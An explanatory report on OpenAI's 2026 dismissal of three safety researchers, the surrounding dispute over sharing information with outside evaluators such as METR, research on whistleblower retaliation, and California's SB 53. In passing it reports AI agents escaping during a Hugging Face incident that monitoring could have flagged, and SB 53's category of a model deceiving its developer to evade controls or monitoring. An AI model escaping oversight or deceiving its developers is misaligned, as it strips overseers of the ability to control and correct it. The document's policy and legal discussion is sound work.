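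OpenAI fired the three researchers on October 1, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported it that day. In its first statement, OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). The newspaper's first version did not name them, but it later named them, citing anonymous sources. The researchers say they did not tell the press and would have preferred to stay out of the news.

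### OpenAI's case

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation on October 9, the day after the researchers published a letter about their dismissal. It wrote on X that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company called this a "significant breach of trust", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

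OpenAI has not publicly said what information the three mishandled, which policies they broke or who, if anyone, received it. The *Wall Street Journal* described the information as model designs, whereas Bloomberg reported that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

A company can have good reasons for saying little. Describing a leaked secret may spread it further, and employers usually keep the details of disciplinary cases private. OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in deciding as a company what outsiders may see. If every safety researcher could make that decision alone, one careless researcher could expose its secrets. But outsiders have to take the company's word that its policies were clear, which is the claim the researchers dispute most directly.

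### The researchers' letter

The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their side in an open letter on October 8, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which oversee safety at the company. They wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders fell "outside the mandates of our jobs". They also denied being the source for The Information, which they said had undermined their attempts to get companies to limit designs that nobody could monitor.

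In Korbak's defence, he and his colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, so OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time", and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood. He also wrote on X that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR, without giving details. He said that "talking to METR" was his job.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reference to "clear policies", although both descriptions could be partly right. OpenAI may have had a clear general rule against sharing confidential information but no clear rule on how much of it staff could share with an invited investigator. In that case, Korbak had to use his judgement each time METR asked a question, and OpenAI could decide afterwards that he had been wrong.

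Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over monitorability, which required talking to outsiders. He says he worked with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. By his account, OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". His managers and the board members he worked with could confirm or contradict most of this. If they knew what he was sharing and let him continue, it would be hard to call his conduct a breach of trust.

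Wang's account concerns access to an executive's messages, not safety organisations. The executive had given her access to an email account so that she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not, and she could not remove it herself. The executive's messages appeared among her own in her inbox. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

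That may be why OpenAI's first statement mentioned "accessing" information as well as handling it. If Wang's account is complete, she lost her job over a mistake she reported herself, and early reports that all three had shared information with an outside group were wrong about her. But her account may be incomplete. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI suspected all three over the contacts with Greenblatt, and the researchers mention rumours that someone had shared a memo meant for the board. They say OpenAI never raised the memo with them.

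The letter is more cautious than some of the coverage suggested. It describes the researchers' conduct as normal at the time and expresses worry that the norms have changed, but it does not allege that OpenAI fired them for raising safety concerns. Balesni went further on X, writing that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) likewise reports that the three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken. The difference would matter in court, where the three would have to show why OpenAI fired them, not only that it treated them unfairly.

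| Subject | Known or reported | Disputed | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak's contacts with METR | He dealt with METR during its investigation | Whether he broke OpenAI's rules | Which messages OpenAI objected to |
| Balesni's outside contacts | He worked with outsiders on monitorability | Whether he stayed within company policy | What he shared, and who at OpenAI knew |
| The executive's email | Wang says she opened a sensitive message | OpenAI has not publicly given its version | What the message said |
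| The article about Astra | OpenAI looked for the source | Whether any of the three was the source | Who the source was |
| Signal chats with Greenblatt | OpenAI reportedly found disappearing messages turned on | Whether anyone sent him confidential information | What the messages said |
| The reason for the firings | OpenAI cites a breach of trust | Whether the researchers' safety work played a part | The findings of OpenAI's investigation |

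### What the disappearing messages can show

The letter does not mention phones, Signal or Greenblatt, and most of what the public knows about them comes from press reports published two weeks later. The disappearing messages look bad for the researchers. People who think a conversation is an ordinary part of their work usually have no reason to delete the record, and a company investigating a leak would naturally want to know why someone had deleted it.

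There are also innocent explanations for the disappearing messages. Many people who handle sensitive material turn the setting on by default, so that anyone who steals their phone can read little. Either person in a Signal chat can also turn it on for both, so Greenblatt may have done it. Using a personal phone and an outside app for work may well have broken a company rule, but that is a lesser offence than disclosing a model's design.

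Deleted messages also deprive both sides of evidence. Unless OpenAI recovered them or found the same information elsewhere, it cannot prove that anyone sent Greenblatt confidential information. Members of Congress repeated in a letter the researchers' claim that they never gave such information to anyone outside the company, but the researchers cannot use the deleted messages to prove it. A researcher who expects to talk regularly to outside experts would be safer using a company-approved channel that keeps a record.

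### Why whistleblower law probably did not protect them

In response to the first reports, Casar wrote that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who was more doubtful. He had no firm opinion on the firings because he did not know what the three had shared, or with whom. He explained that California law protects whistleblowers from dismissal when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not when they go to the press or another private outsider. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this did not make the firings right.

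Section 1102.5 does not quite cover reports to METR. It protects reports to "another employee" with authority to investigate a violation. METR had OpenAI's permission to investigate, but its staff were not OpenAI employees. Two and a half weeks before the firings, Sam Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", but such access would not make them employees in the legal sense. The section also covers testimony to a public body that is conducting an investigation, but METR is private. SB 53, California's newer law for frontier AI, does not list private evaluators as recipients of protected reports either.

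Legal protection can depend on what an employee discloses as well as who receives it. An engineer who answers an evaluator's question about how an agent escaped may not be reporting that anyone broke the law, and so may not be protected. OpenAI's written reporting policy would not provide the missing protection, since it mainly covers reports inside the company and disclosures that the law already protects.

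The researchers and their supporters reply that working with the evaluators was part of the job. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, points out that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. The firings came two days after OpenAI signed the White House Accord, which commits it to working with an outside auditor. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, so he is an advocate in this dispute, but the contradiction he describes is real if the three shared only what their jobs required.

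The case is less clear if the researchers shared more. A company can promise outsiders access and still insist on choosing what they see, just as a company that opens its accounts to an auditor has not given all its accountants permission to send him files. Nolan describes OpenAI as distinguishing between sanctioned and unsanctioned sharing at a time when the industry is starting to give safety groups access. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what sharing it permitted in September.

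Even if the reply is correct, it rebuts the charge of misconduct but does not give the researchers a legal claim. Suppose OpenAI told Korbak to answer METR's questions and later disliked one of his answers. Under at-will employment, OpenAI could generally still dismiss him, because no statute forbids firing someone for following an instruction in a way the employer later regrets. He would need to show that OpenAI's real reason for firing him was illegal.

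The researchers' best legal claim would probably rest on what they said inside the company. If one of them had told a manager that OpenAI was breaking the law, for instance by misleading the public about how well it could monitor Astra, section 1102.5 would protect that report. A court would then apply the same two-step test as in Devin Kim's case, and the Signal chats might help OpenAI show that it would have fired the researcher anyway. However, the letter does not mention any such report. It says only that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly.

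### Neither whistleblowers in law nor ordinary leakers

The three researchers say they were working with outsiders on a danger that OpenAI's chief scientist had discussed in public, and on an incident that OpenAI had asked METR to examine. None of them claims to have exposed wrongdoing or a hidden danger. Casar called them whistleblowers, which implies that they revealed something OpenAI wanted to hide, but they deny doing so.

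The researchers also differ from the usual picture of a leaker, who gives secrets to someone with no right to them. OpenAI had invited in both METR and Redwood, where Greenblatt worked. If the Signal chats were about the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers may have been talking informally to someone whose organisation OpenAI had already trusted. If the chats were about Astra's design, Redwood's invitation probably did not cover them, even if the researchers sincerely believed that outside scrutiny would make the model safer.

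OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over a document he had shared with outside researchers. In his case, as in Balesni's, the employee decided what was sensitive, and the company disagreed only after the information had gone out. Both men say they removed sensitive details first, but Balesni adds that his managers and some directors knew what he was doing. If so, his position would be stronger than that of Aschenbrenner, who did not claim that anyone had approved the document.

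The law does not clearly protect people in this position. They may help an investigation that the public depends on, yet their protection rests almost entirely on their employer's goodwill. When an evaluator has six days and must ask a contact for information, the contact takes a personal risk with each answer. A cautious contact might refuse to say anything that a manager had not approved in writing, and the evaluator would learn less. No single engineer would have to decide what to reveal if the evaluator could look at records directly, as "employee-like access" implies.

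### What the three lost and kept

All three lost their salaries and, under the usual terms, any unvested equity. None has published the amounts. Like Coxon, they could criticise OpenAI with less fear of losing any equity they had already earned there.

The three researchers had better prospects than most people who lose a job this way. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other misbehaviour. Wang had also coined the term "pacing", made famous by the July petition that 394 OpenAI employees eventually signed. People in the field knew the researchers' work before OpenAI accused them, so a prospective employer could weigh the accusation against that work.

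The accusation could still hurt them. Outside evaluators and safety teams depend on companies to show them secrets, so "breach of trust" is among the most damaging things a former employer could say about someone who wants that work. Margaret Mitchell continued her career after Google's statement about her, but at a company known for making models openly available. Someone with one year's experience and no publications would have had far more trouble answering the same charge, and might not have found a newspaper willing to print the answer.

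### Fear among those who stayed

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the firings, and what OpenAI said about them, had made their former coworkers afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. They warned that if conduct that was acceptable a month earlier could now end in sudden dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

The fired researchers are not neutral witnesses, and no survey shows how many OpenAI employees have become more cautious. But greater caution is plausible even if OpenAI was right to fire the three. Staff know that these colleagues lost their jobs after talking to outside experts or, in one case, apparently after opening an email. Because staff do not know which act broke the rules, they will probably avoid permitted conversations as well as forbidden ones. The reported phone checks also give them reason to worry about their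 private messages.

Some caution might be healthy. OpenAI's appeal to "a high degree of trust" recalls Joshua Achiam's objection to the Right to Warn letter. If the three did give away design secrets, keeping them on could have made other teams more guarded. The researchers care about trust too, but by trust they meant that people should be able to disagree and consult outsiders without fear.

OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without discussing the three. The researchers asked it to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A written rule could specify which organisations staff may contact, what they may share, which messaging apps they may use and who can approve exceptions. It would protect OpenAI's secrets better than an unwritten norm and let employees show that they had followed it. Their other two requests were for OpenAI to keep its public promises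 to outside auditors, especially METR, and to avoid further steps that make its models harder to monitor.

### Earlier warnings about monitoring

Two days before the firings, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that, months before the agents escaped, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

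The emails help explain why a safety researcher might value outside contacts, though they are not evidence about why OpenAI fired Wang, Korbak and Balesni. The two employees had warned the right people about a real weakness, but those people also wanted to meet a release date. An outside evaluator has no such deadline, but it cannot order the company to do anything.

OpenAI later gave the warnings some support. On October 29 it said that it had replayed the Hugging Face incident through new monitoring systems, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI knew what it was looking for in this test, so the systems might have done worse at the time, but the result suggests that better monitoring could have given staff more than a day to intervene. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) adds that, according to a Reuters report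 citing five people familiar with the company, employees had raised concerns even before ChatGPT's launch in 2022.

### The letter from House Democrats

Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on October 29, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to fire them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. OpenAI's August reply to Casar had not mentioned the two employees' warnings, and the lawmakers asked about the incidents again. They sent 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of November 13.

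The lawmakers also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to continue a pause in OpenAI's work on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. According to the letter, the pause covered training, testing and the models' use of tools. The whistleblower promise would be hard to apply to this dispute, because OpenAI says it fired the three for something else. It would help future employees only if it defined what counts as safety information and named the outsiders who could receive it.

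OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer by early December. It had no legal duty to reply, since the letter was a request from individual members of Congress, not a subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has more power, and around the time of the firings he issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. An employee who reasonably believed that OpenAI had broken the law would be protected if she gave her evidence to his office, but not if she gave it to METR.

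OpenAI has kept bringing in some outside experts. On November 2 it announced that researchers from Cathedral Systems would work with its teams and models in a new security programme. This eases the three researchers' fear that the company would use their dismissal as a pretext to shut such experts out, but it does not show whether METR will get the continuing access that Altman endorsed in September.

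## What research on whistleblowers says about rank, money and retaliation

The disputes at Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic involve few people, and most became public because someone was well known, sued or went to the press. Researchers have studied thousands of whistleblowers in other industries, so they can compare what happens to people of different ranks. Most of this research concerns fraud or ordinary workplace misconduct, and surveys of AI staff are still few and weak.

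### Who sees wrongdoing, who reports it and who is punished

A 2011 survey of US workers, reported by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, found that 45% had seen wrongdoing. Of those, 65% reported it, and 22% of the people who reported it said they had suffered retaliation. Among witnesses who stayed silent, 46% gave fear of retaliation as the reason. In a workforce of 1,000, that would mean 450 witnesses, about 290 of whom reported what they saw. About 64 people would have suffered retaliation, slightly fewer than the 72 who kept quiet out of fear.

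Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied 5,138 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012 under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. Among the employees whose court papers they obtained, rank-and-file staff brought about 59% of the lawsuits, middle managers 27% and upper managers 4%. These shares don't show that junior staff are more willing to report, because companies employ far more of them and nobody knows how many people at each level saw the fraud and said nothing.

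### Why senior staff are more likely to speak up

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. A correlation measures how closely two things, such as rank and reporting, vary together. According to *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, the 2005 paper said that older, longer-serving employees at higher levels are "more likely to have the commitment and power to employ voice" than to leave. Later research mostly agrees that people with higher positions, better pay and stronger performance report more often, but the results for age and length of service conflict.

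Senior employees may be more likely to report wrongdoing because they can reach someone with the power to act, may see reporting as part of their job, and are more likely to be believed. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007), which examined reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, found some evidence about credibility. Half of the financial analysts who exposed a fraud were on a well-known list of the best in their industry, compared with about 10% of other analysts covering the same companies. But analysts are outsiders whom the company cannot fire, so the comparison with employees is loose.

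Many studies of whistleblowing ask people whether they would report wrongdoing, rather than whether they have. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that personal and workplace characteristics were more closely related to the intention to report than to actual reporting. *Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) notes that scholars had since repeated the concern that hypothetical answers do not predict behaviour, but had done little to test it. A survey in which most AI researchers said they would report a dangerous model would therefore be weak evidence of how many actually would.

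### Why rank does not reliably prevent retaliation

The characteristics that make people speak up do not necessarily protect them afterwards. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran concluded that the best predictors of retaliation might be features of the whistleblower's situation, such as support at work.

Rehg, Miceli and colleagues (2008) studied rank and gender together in *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*. According to INFORMS, which published the research, they surveyed a US military unit with 9,900 staff, two-thirds of them civilians, and 3,288 (33%) replied. Of these, 37% had seen wrongdoing in the past year. Women reported more retaliation than men. Power in the organisation helped protect men, but a woman with significant power "still wasn't protected", Miceli said. Both men and women suffered more retaliation when colleagues supported them less.

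These results come from one organisation and depend on what people perceived as retaliation. Someone may mistake an honest poor appraisal for a reprisal, or never learn that a manager blocked her promotion. Experiments avoid this problem by holding the complaint constant. The management scholars Timothy Kundro and Nancy Rothbard ran four studies of people who raise moral objections at work. Whistleblower Network News' *Research Points to Gender Disparities in Whistleblower Retaliation* reports that both men and women retaliated more against powerful women than against men of similar rank. In one experiment, the objector was called either Kevin or Kate, according to a summary by the business school Wharton (2023). Such an experiment isolates the effect of gender better than a survey, but its participants were not making decisions about a real colleague's career.

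Dey and colleagues found that retaliation did not vary much with the whistleblower's rank. They mention this only briefly and do not publish the figures. Their sample also included so few upper managers that they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, their finding and the military survey both count against the idea that seniority reliably protects whistleblowers.

One explanation is that seniority makes a report more threatening as well as more credible. An executive can ignore a junior analyst's complaint, but a vice president may be able to take hers to the board. Senior people also often accuse their peers or the chief executive, who have the power to remove them. This explanation fits the dismissals of Timnit Gebru and Ryan Beiermeister, but the research does not test it directly.

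The overall rate of retaliation depends heavily on whom researchers count.

| Evidence | People counted | Share reporting retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 survey of US workers | Everyone who reported wrongdoing | 22% |
| Dey and colleagues | 897 employees who complained internally and later sued | About 80% |
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 named employees who exposed fraud at large companies | 82% |

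The survey includes minor complaints that a manager may have fixed the same day, whereas the other two samples consist of serious disputes that reached court or the news. Dismissal was the most common reprisal in the lawsuits, in 37% of cases, followed by harassment in 16%. In the military unit, where dismissal is harder, people who suffered retaliation more often described poor appraisals, closer scrutiny by managers, or colleagues withholding information they needed for their work. A safety researcher who lost access to test results like this might keep her salary but be unable to do her job.

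### Income and careers after a report

Dey and colleagues also traced whistleblowers' careers, using the profiles of 89 people on a professional networking site. The average gap before their next job was 1.1 years overall and 1.4 years for rank-and-file staff, while upper managers had no gap. Among the whistleblowers, 52% took a job at least as good as their old one, 10% took a worse one, and 21% became self-employed. About a third changed industry.

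To estimate lost income, the researchers matched 86 whistleblowers with colleagues of similar age and position at the same company. The whistleblowers' incomes were about 7% to 9% lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year, and the gap was still there ten years after the lawsuit. They were also more likely to face court judgments and claims on their property, especially in the first year, but no more likely to go bankrupt or divorce. The income losses fell on rank-and-file staff and middle managers, while upper managers had higher incomes five years later.

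This is the best evidence that money and rank soften the consequences of reporting, but it is weaker than it looks. The researchers could not see anyone's salary, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. Someone who lost a large salary but kept the same house would appear to have lost nothing, and a wealthy executive can keep the house more easily than a clerk can. The career sample also included only six upper managers, and none of them moved to an equal or better job. Two took worse jobs and three became self-employed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that senior people escaped unharmed.

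People who never worked again may also be less likely to keep an online profile, so the career figures are probably too optimistic. Dyck and colleagues concluded that employees "seem to lose outright", and the two studies differ partly because they counted different people. Dyck and colleagues examined all reported frauds at large US companies over nine years, but could follow only the 17 employees whose names became public. The lawyer for one of them, a Xerox employee, said his client would never get a job in corporate America again.

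### Race, immigration status and contract work

Evidence on these three subjects is thin. Rehg and colleagues examined gender and power, and Dey and colleagues matched people by employer, position, age and usually gender, but not by race or immigration status. The finding that rank protected men better than women makes it plausible that rank also protects white staff better than Black staff. But nobody can calculate from these studies how much more a Black woman in Gebru's position risked than a white man would have.

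The average whistleblower in the lawsuits took about 400 days to start another job, but foreign staff dismissed while on H-1B visas generally get only 60 days to find one. AI researchers may find work faster than the people in that sample, and some of those people may have chosen to wait, but a visa holder cannot choose to wait that long.

Some of the people who filed False Claims Act lawsuits were contractors, but the research on careers and income covered only employees. The evidence on AI contractors is mostly about company rules. In July 2025, one AI company told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that contractors and former employees had fewer reporting channels and less protection from retaliation than current staff. This is evidence of weaker formal protection, but it doesn't establish how often contractors lose their work after speaking up.

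### The people missing from the studies

Studies of whistleblowers leave out anyone who was too frightened to report wrongdoing. This selection bias could hide a large difference between junior and senior staff.

Dey and colleagues found that retaliation varied little with rank. That could be true of the people who sued, but it may be a poor guide to the risk for people who did not dare to speak up. Suppose 100 junior researchers notice a danger. Ten of them speak up because they have savings and another job offer, and the company punishes two. It would have punished 45 of the other 90 if they had spoken. The risk to the whole group is therefore 47%, but a study of those who spoke up would put it at 20%. If 100 senior researchers all spoke up and the company punished 20, the study would find no difference by rank.

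Dyck and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their own work. They assume that people speak up only when they expect to gain more than they lose, and argue that studying only those who spoke up therefore understates the average loss from doing so and overstates the average gain.

In the other direction, lawsuits over-represent complaints that went badly, because an employee has no reason to sue a company that fixes the problem and thanks her. About 2,500 False Claims Act lawsuits from the years Dey and colleagues studied also remained sealed. Some stayed sealed because the whistleblower, typically still working for the accused company, had persuaded a judge to keep them secret. The sample therefore lacks some people who kept their jobs.

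Collections of AI cases have similar gaps. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) found more than 70 cases concerning AI safety or major technology companies and by March 2026 had published 22, six with named whistleblowers. It reports that all six received public support and that every case had some effect on the company. It also fairly observes that outcomes for individuals are "not universally negative". One of the six, Shane Jones, still worked at Microsoft after warning publicly about its image generator. But AIWI built the collection from public information, so an engineer whose warning changed nothing and attracted no attention would be unlikely to appear in it. The cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating the odds for an unknown employee.

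### What AI company staff report

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of the AI workers who took part said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

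The survey is weak evidence about frontier AI companies because its response rate is unknown. "AI workers" is also a broad group, and staying silent about an accuracy problem is very different from hiding a danger to the public. The reasons people gave for staying silent are more useful than the headline number. If people fear blacklisting about as much as losing equity, protecting their equity will not be enough to make them speak.

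AIWI has been running a more relevant survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can answer questions about what concerns they could raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. To keep out impostors without identifying anyone, the survey includes questions about small details that only people in the industry would know. AIWI has promised a report. Because staff choose whether to take part, even a large number of answers would not show how common a fear is. AIWI also campaigns for stronger protections, so people who are already worried about retaliation may be more likely to respond.

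AIWI had earlier interviewed current and former staff, and its campaign statement, *Call on AI Companies*, reports that many did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One said they were "not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures", and one expected subtle consequences rather than dismissal. That expectation resembles what the military staff described, and it helps explain why counting dismissals would miss much of the pressure on employees.

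Other reports cover opinions about AI more than the risks of voicing them. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who thought that the models' power was dangerously outpacing human control. Both reports suggest that many people have concerns, but they don't show how many have tried to raise them or what happened when they did.

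Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers were leading the dissent at AI companies. This fits the finding that people with more standing are more willing to speak up, though elite researchers are also the staff reporters are most likely to know.

### Whether financial rewards work

The strongest evidence about what helps is about money. Under the False Claims Act, a successful whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of what the government recovers if the Department of Justice joins the case, and 25% to 30% if it does not. Dey and colleagues studied three appeals-court decisions that made lawsuits more profitable in some parts of the country, comparing courts there with courts elsewhere before and after each decision.

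Lawsuits rose by 6.9% in the affected courts. The data did not support critics' arguments that rewards attract baseless claims and encourage staff to bypass their employer. The department investigated the average case for 36.5% longer, which suggests that it took the extra claims seriously, and the share of cases it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%. A company may settle a weak case to avoid a trial, but more baseless claims would normally have led to quicker dismissals. The proportion of whistleblowers who had first complained internally did not fall.

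Dyck and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared industries. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government is a big customer and whistleblowers can therefore earn rewards under the False Claims Act, but only 14% in other industries.

Dey and colleagues calculate that a whistleblower could expect about $140,000 on average, enough to outweigh many years of lost income. They multiply the 18.5% chance of a settlement by the average settlement of $3.8 million and the whistleblower's typical share of 20%. But on the same figures, more than four in five whistleblowers receive nothing, and the rest wait about four years on average to be paid. A senior engineer with savings can take that risk more easily than a data labeller who needs next month's wages. Rewards therefore encourage reporting without necessarily making it safer for people with little money.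 Emergency grants or quick interim pay would address that problem better, though these studies did not test either.

### Anonymity, legal protection and support from colleagues

Many whistleblowers hide their names when they can. Ten of the 27 employees in the fraud cases Dyck and colleagues studied did so. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* reports that 16 of the 30 anonymous disclosures the organisation selected between March 2025 and February 2026 concerned AI safety, more than all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. These numbers show that people want anonymity, but they don't measure how well it protects them. If only five people know a test result, leaving out a name will not hide the source for long, and AIWI's case collection says that OpenAI built a tool to work out which employees had access to leaked information.

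Most employees in the False Claims Act cases who complained internally went to a supervisor or top management, and only 2% to 4% used an official hotline. Complaints that a hotline resolved would not have led to lawsuits, so the true share may be higher. Dey and colleagues also cite research by Eugene Soltes, who tested the hotlines of 250 companies and found obstacles at 20% of them, including wrong phone numbers and broken websites. An AI company could rule out such faults by having an outsider send test reports.

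Evidence that legal protection encourages reporting is weaker than the evidence for rewards. The share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13% after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected them from retaliation. This does not show that the law failed, because other reforms made auditors and regulators more active at the same time, which would reduce the employees' share even if they reported just as often. The data also covered only about two years after the Act. Still, as Dyck and colleagues point out, keeping a job is a small benefit if colleagues shun the employee or the company collapses. AIWI advises people to consult a lawyer before disclosing anything, which is sensible given how much depends on the recipient, but these studies did not measure whether people with lawyers suffered less.

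Support from colleagues was associated with less severe retaliation in the military survey, but the cause is uncertain, since colleagues may avoid someone because managers have already retaliated against her. How people phrase an objection may also matter. Women in Kundro and Rothbard's experiments were penalised less when they presented their objection as a matter of the organisation's interests, and Wharton therefore recommends this approach. An employee might say, for example, that releasing a faulty model would harm the company. Kundro argued that women should not have to change their behaviour and that employers should remove the bias.

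### How far the findings apply to AI

The evidence on rewards is the hardest to transfer to AI companies. The False Claims Act pays whistleblowers from money that a company took by fraud, and more than half of the lawsuits concerned the federal health department. If a company lawfully releases a dangerous model, the government recovers no money to share. Rewards for AI whistleblowers would have to come from fines or a public fund, and someone would have to decide which warnings had been worth paying for. A regulator can check a false invoice against records, but a warning that a future model might escape control could be reasonable even if it never came true.

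Findings about retaliation probably apply more widely, because they depend less on whether anyone broke the law. The military survey covered waste, mismanagement and safety as well as crime, and Kundro and Rothbard studied moral objections. These complaints are closer to safety researchers' warnings than a fraud lawsuit is. Legislators have also considered protecting such warnings. The Institute for Law & AI cites a Colorado bill that would have protected AI staff who reported a substantial risk to public safety "even if the developer is not out of compliance with any law".

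A drop of $6,500 a year is tiny compared with the equity an engineer at Anthropic can lose by leaving early, though the engineer is also more likely to have savings. Changing employers within the field may also be harder, since so few companies train frontier models.

Rank may matter more for AI warnings than for reports of fraud. A junior accountant with copies of false invoices can prove her claim to a stranger. A junior researcher who thinks a model is becoming too dangerous often has to ask people to trust her judgement, and they are more likely to trust someone they have heard of.

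## California's SB 53 and the laws of New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 protects people based on the work they do, regardless of rank. It covers a first-year safety evaluator who reports a catastrophic danger, but probably not a vice president of sales who does the same. New York and the European Union protect a wider range of people, including many contractors, though the EU covers only reports of possible violations of the law.

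### Who is covered and which dangers count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates, are "large" and have extra duties. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as large. That list is probably out of date, because SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February added an affiliate with far more revenue, and other companies have kept training bigger models.

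A "covered employee" is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this leads to death, injury or property damage;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
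- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A court could read "responsible for" broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights. It could also limit the phrase to a company's safety team, or to the part of that team that handles catastrophic risks. The Institute thinks most staff whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but no employee can be sure until a court decides.

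Covered employees can report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

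These conditions exclude some serious dangers. If a person directs a model to carry out a cyberattack, the risk does not count as catastrophic, however great the damage. In Bullock and Arnold's example, a model could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage through cyberattacks, but its evaluators could not easily report this as a catastrophic risk. Their company also misrepresents its test results in public. If it also misstated how it had followed its published safety framework, the evaluators could report that as a violation.

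The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. Luskin (2025) objects in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that lawful government activity can still be deadly, citing atomic tests in Nevada. The exclusion matters more as AI companies take on military work.

An employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, as under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. But the death threshold is hard to apply, because nobody knows how to calculate whether a new model would contribute to 40 deaths or 60. The Institute worries that this uncertainty will stop people from reporting.

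### Where a covered employee can report

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to a manager or anyone else with authority over her, to a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem, to a federal authority, or to the Attorney General. Luskin points out that the law does not specify whether it means the state or the US Attorney General. It probably means California's, because it also lets staff use the state office's hotline, and the US Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway. It is less clear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

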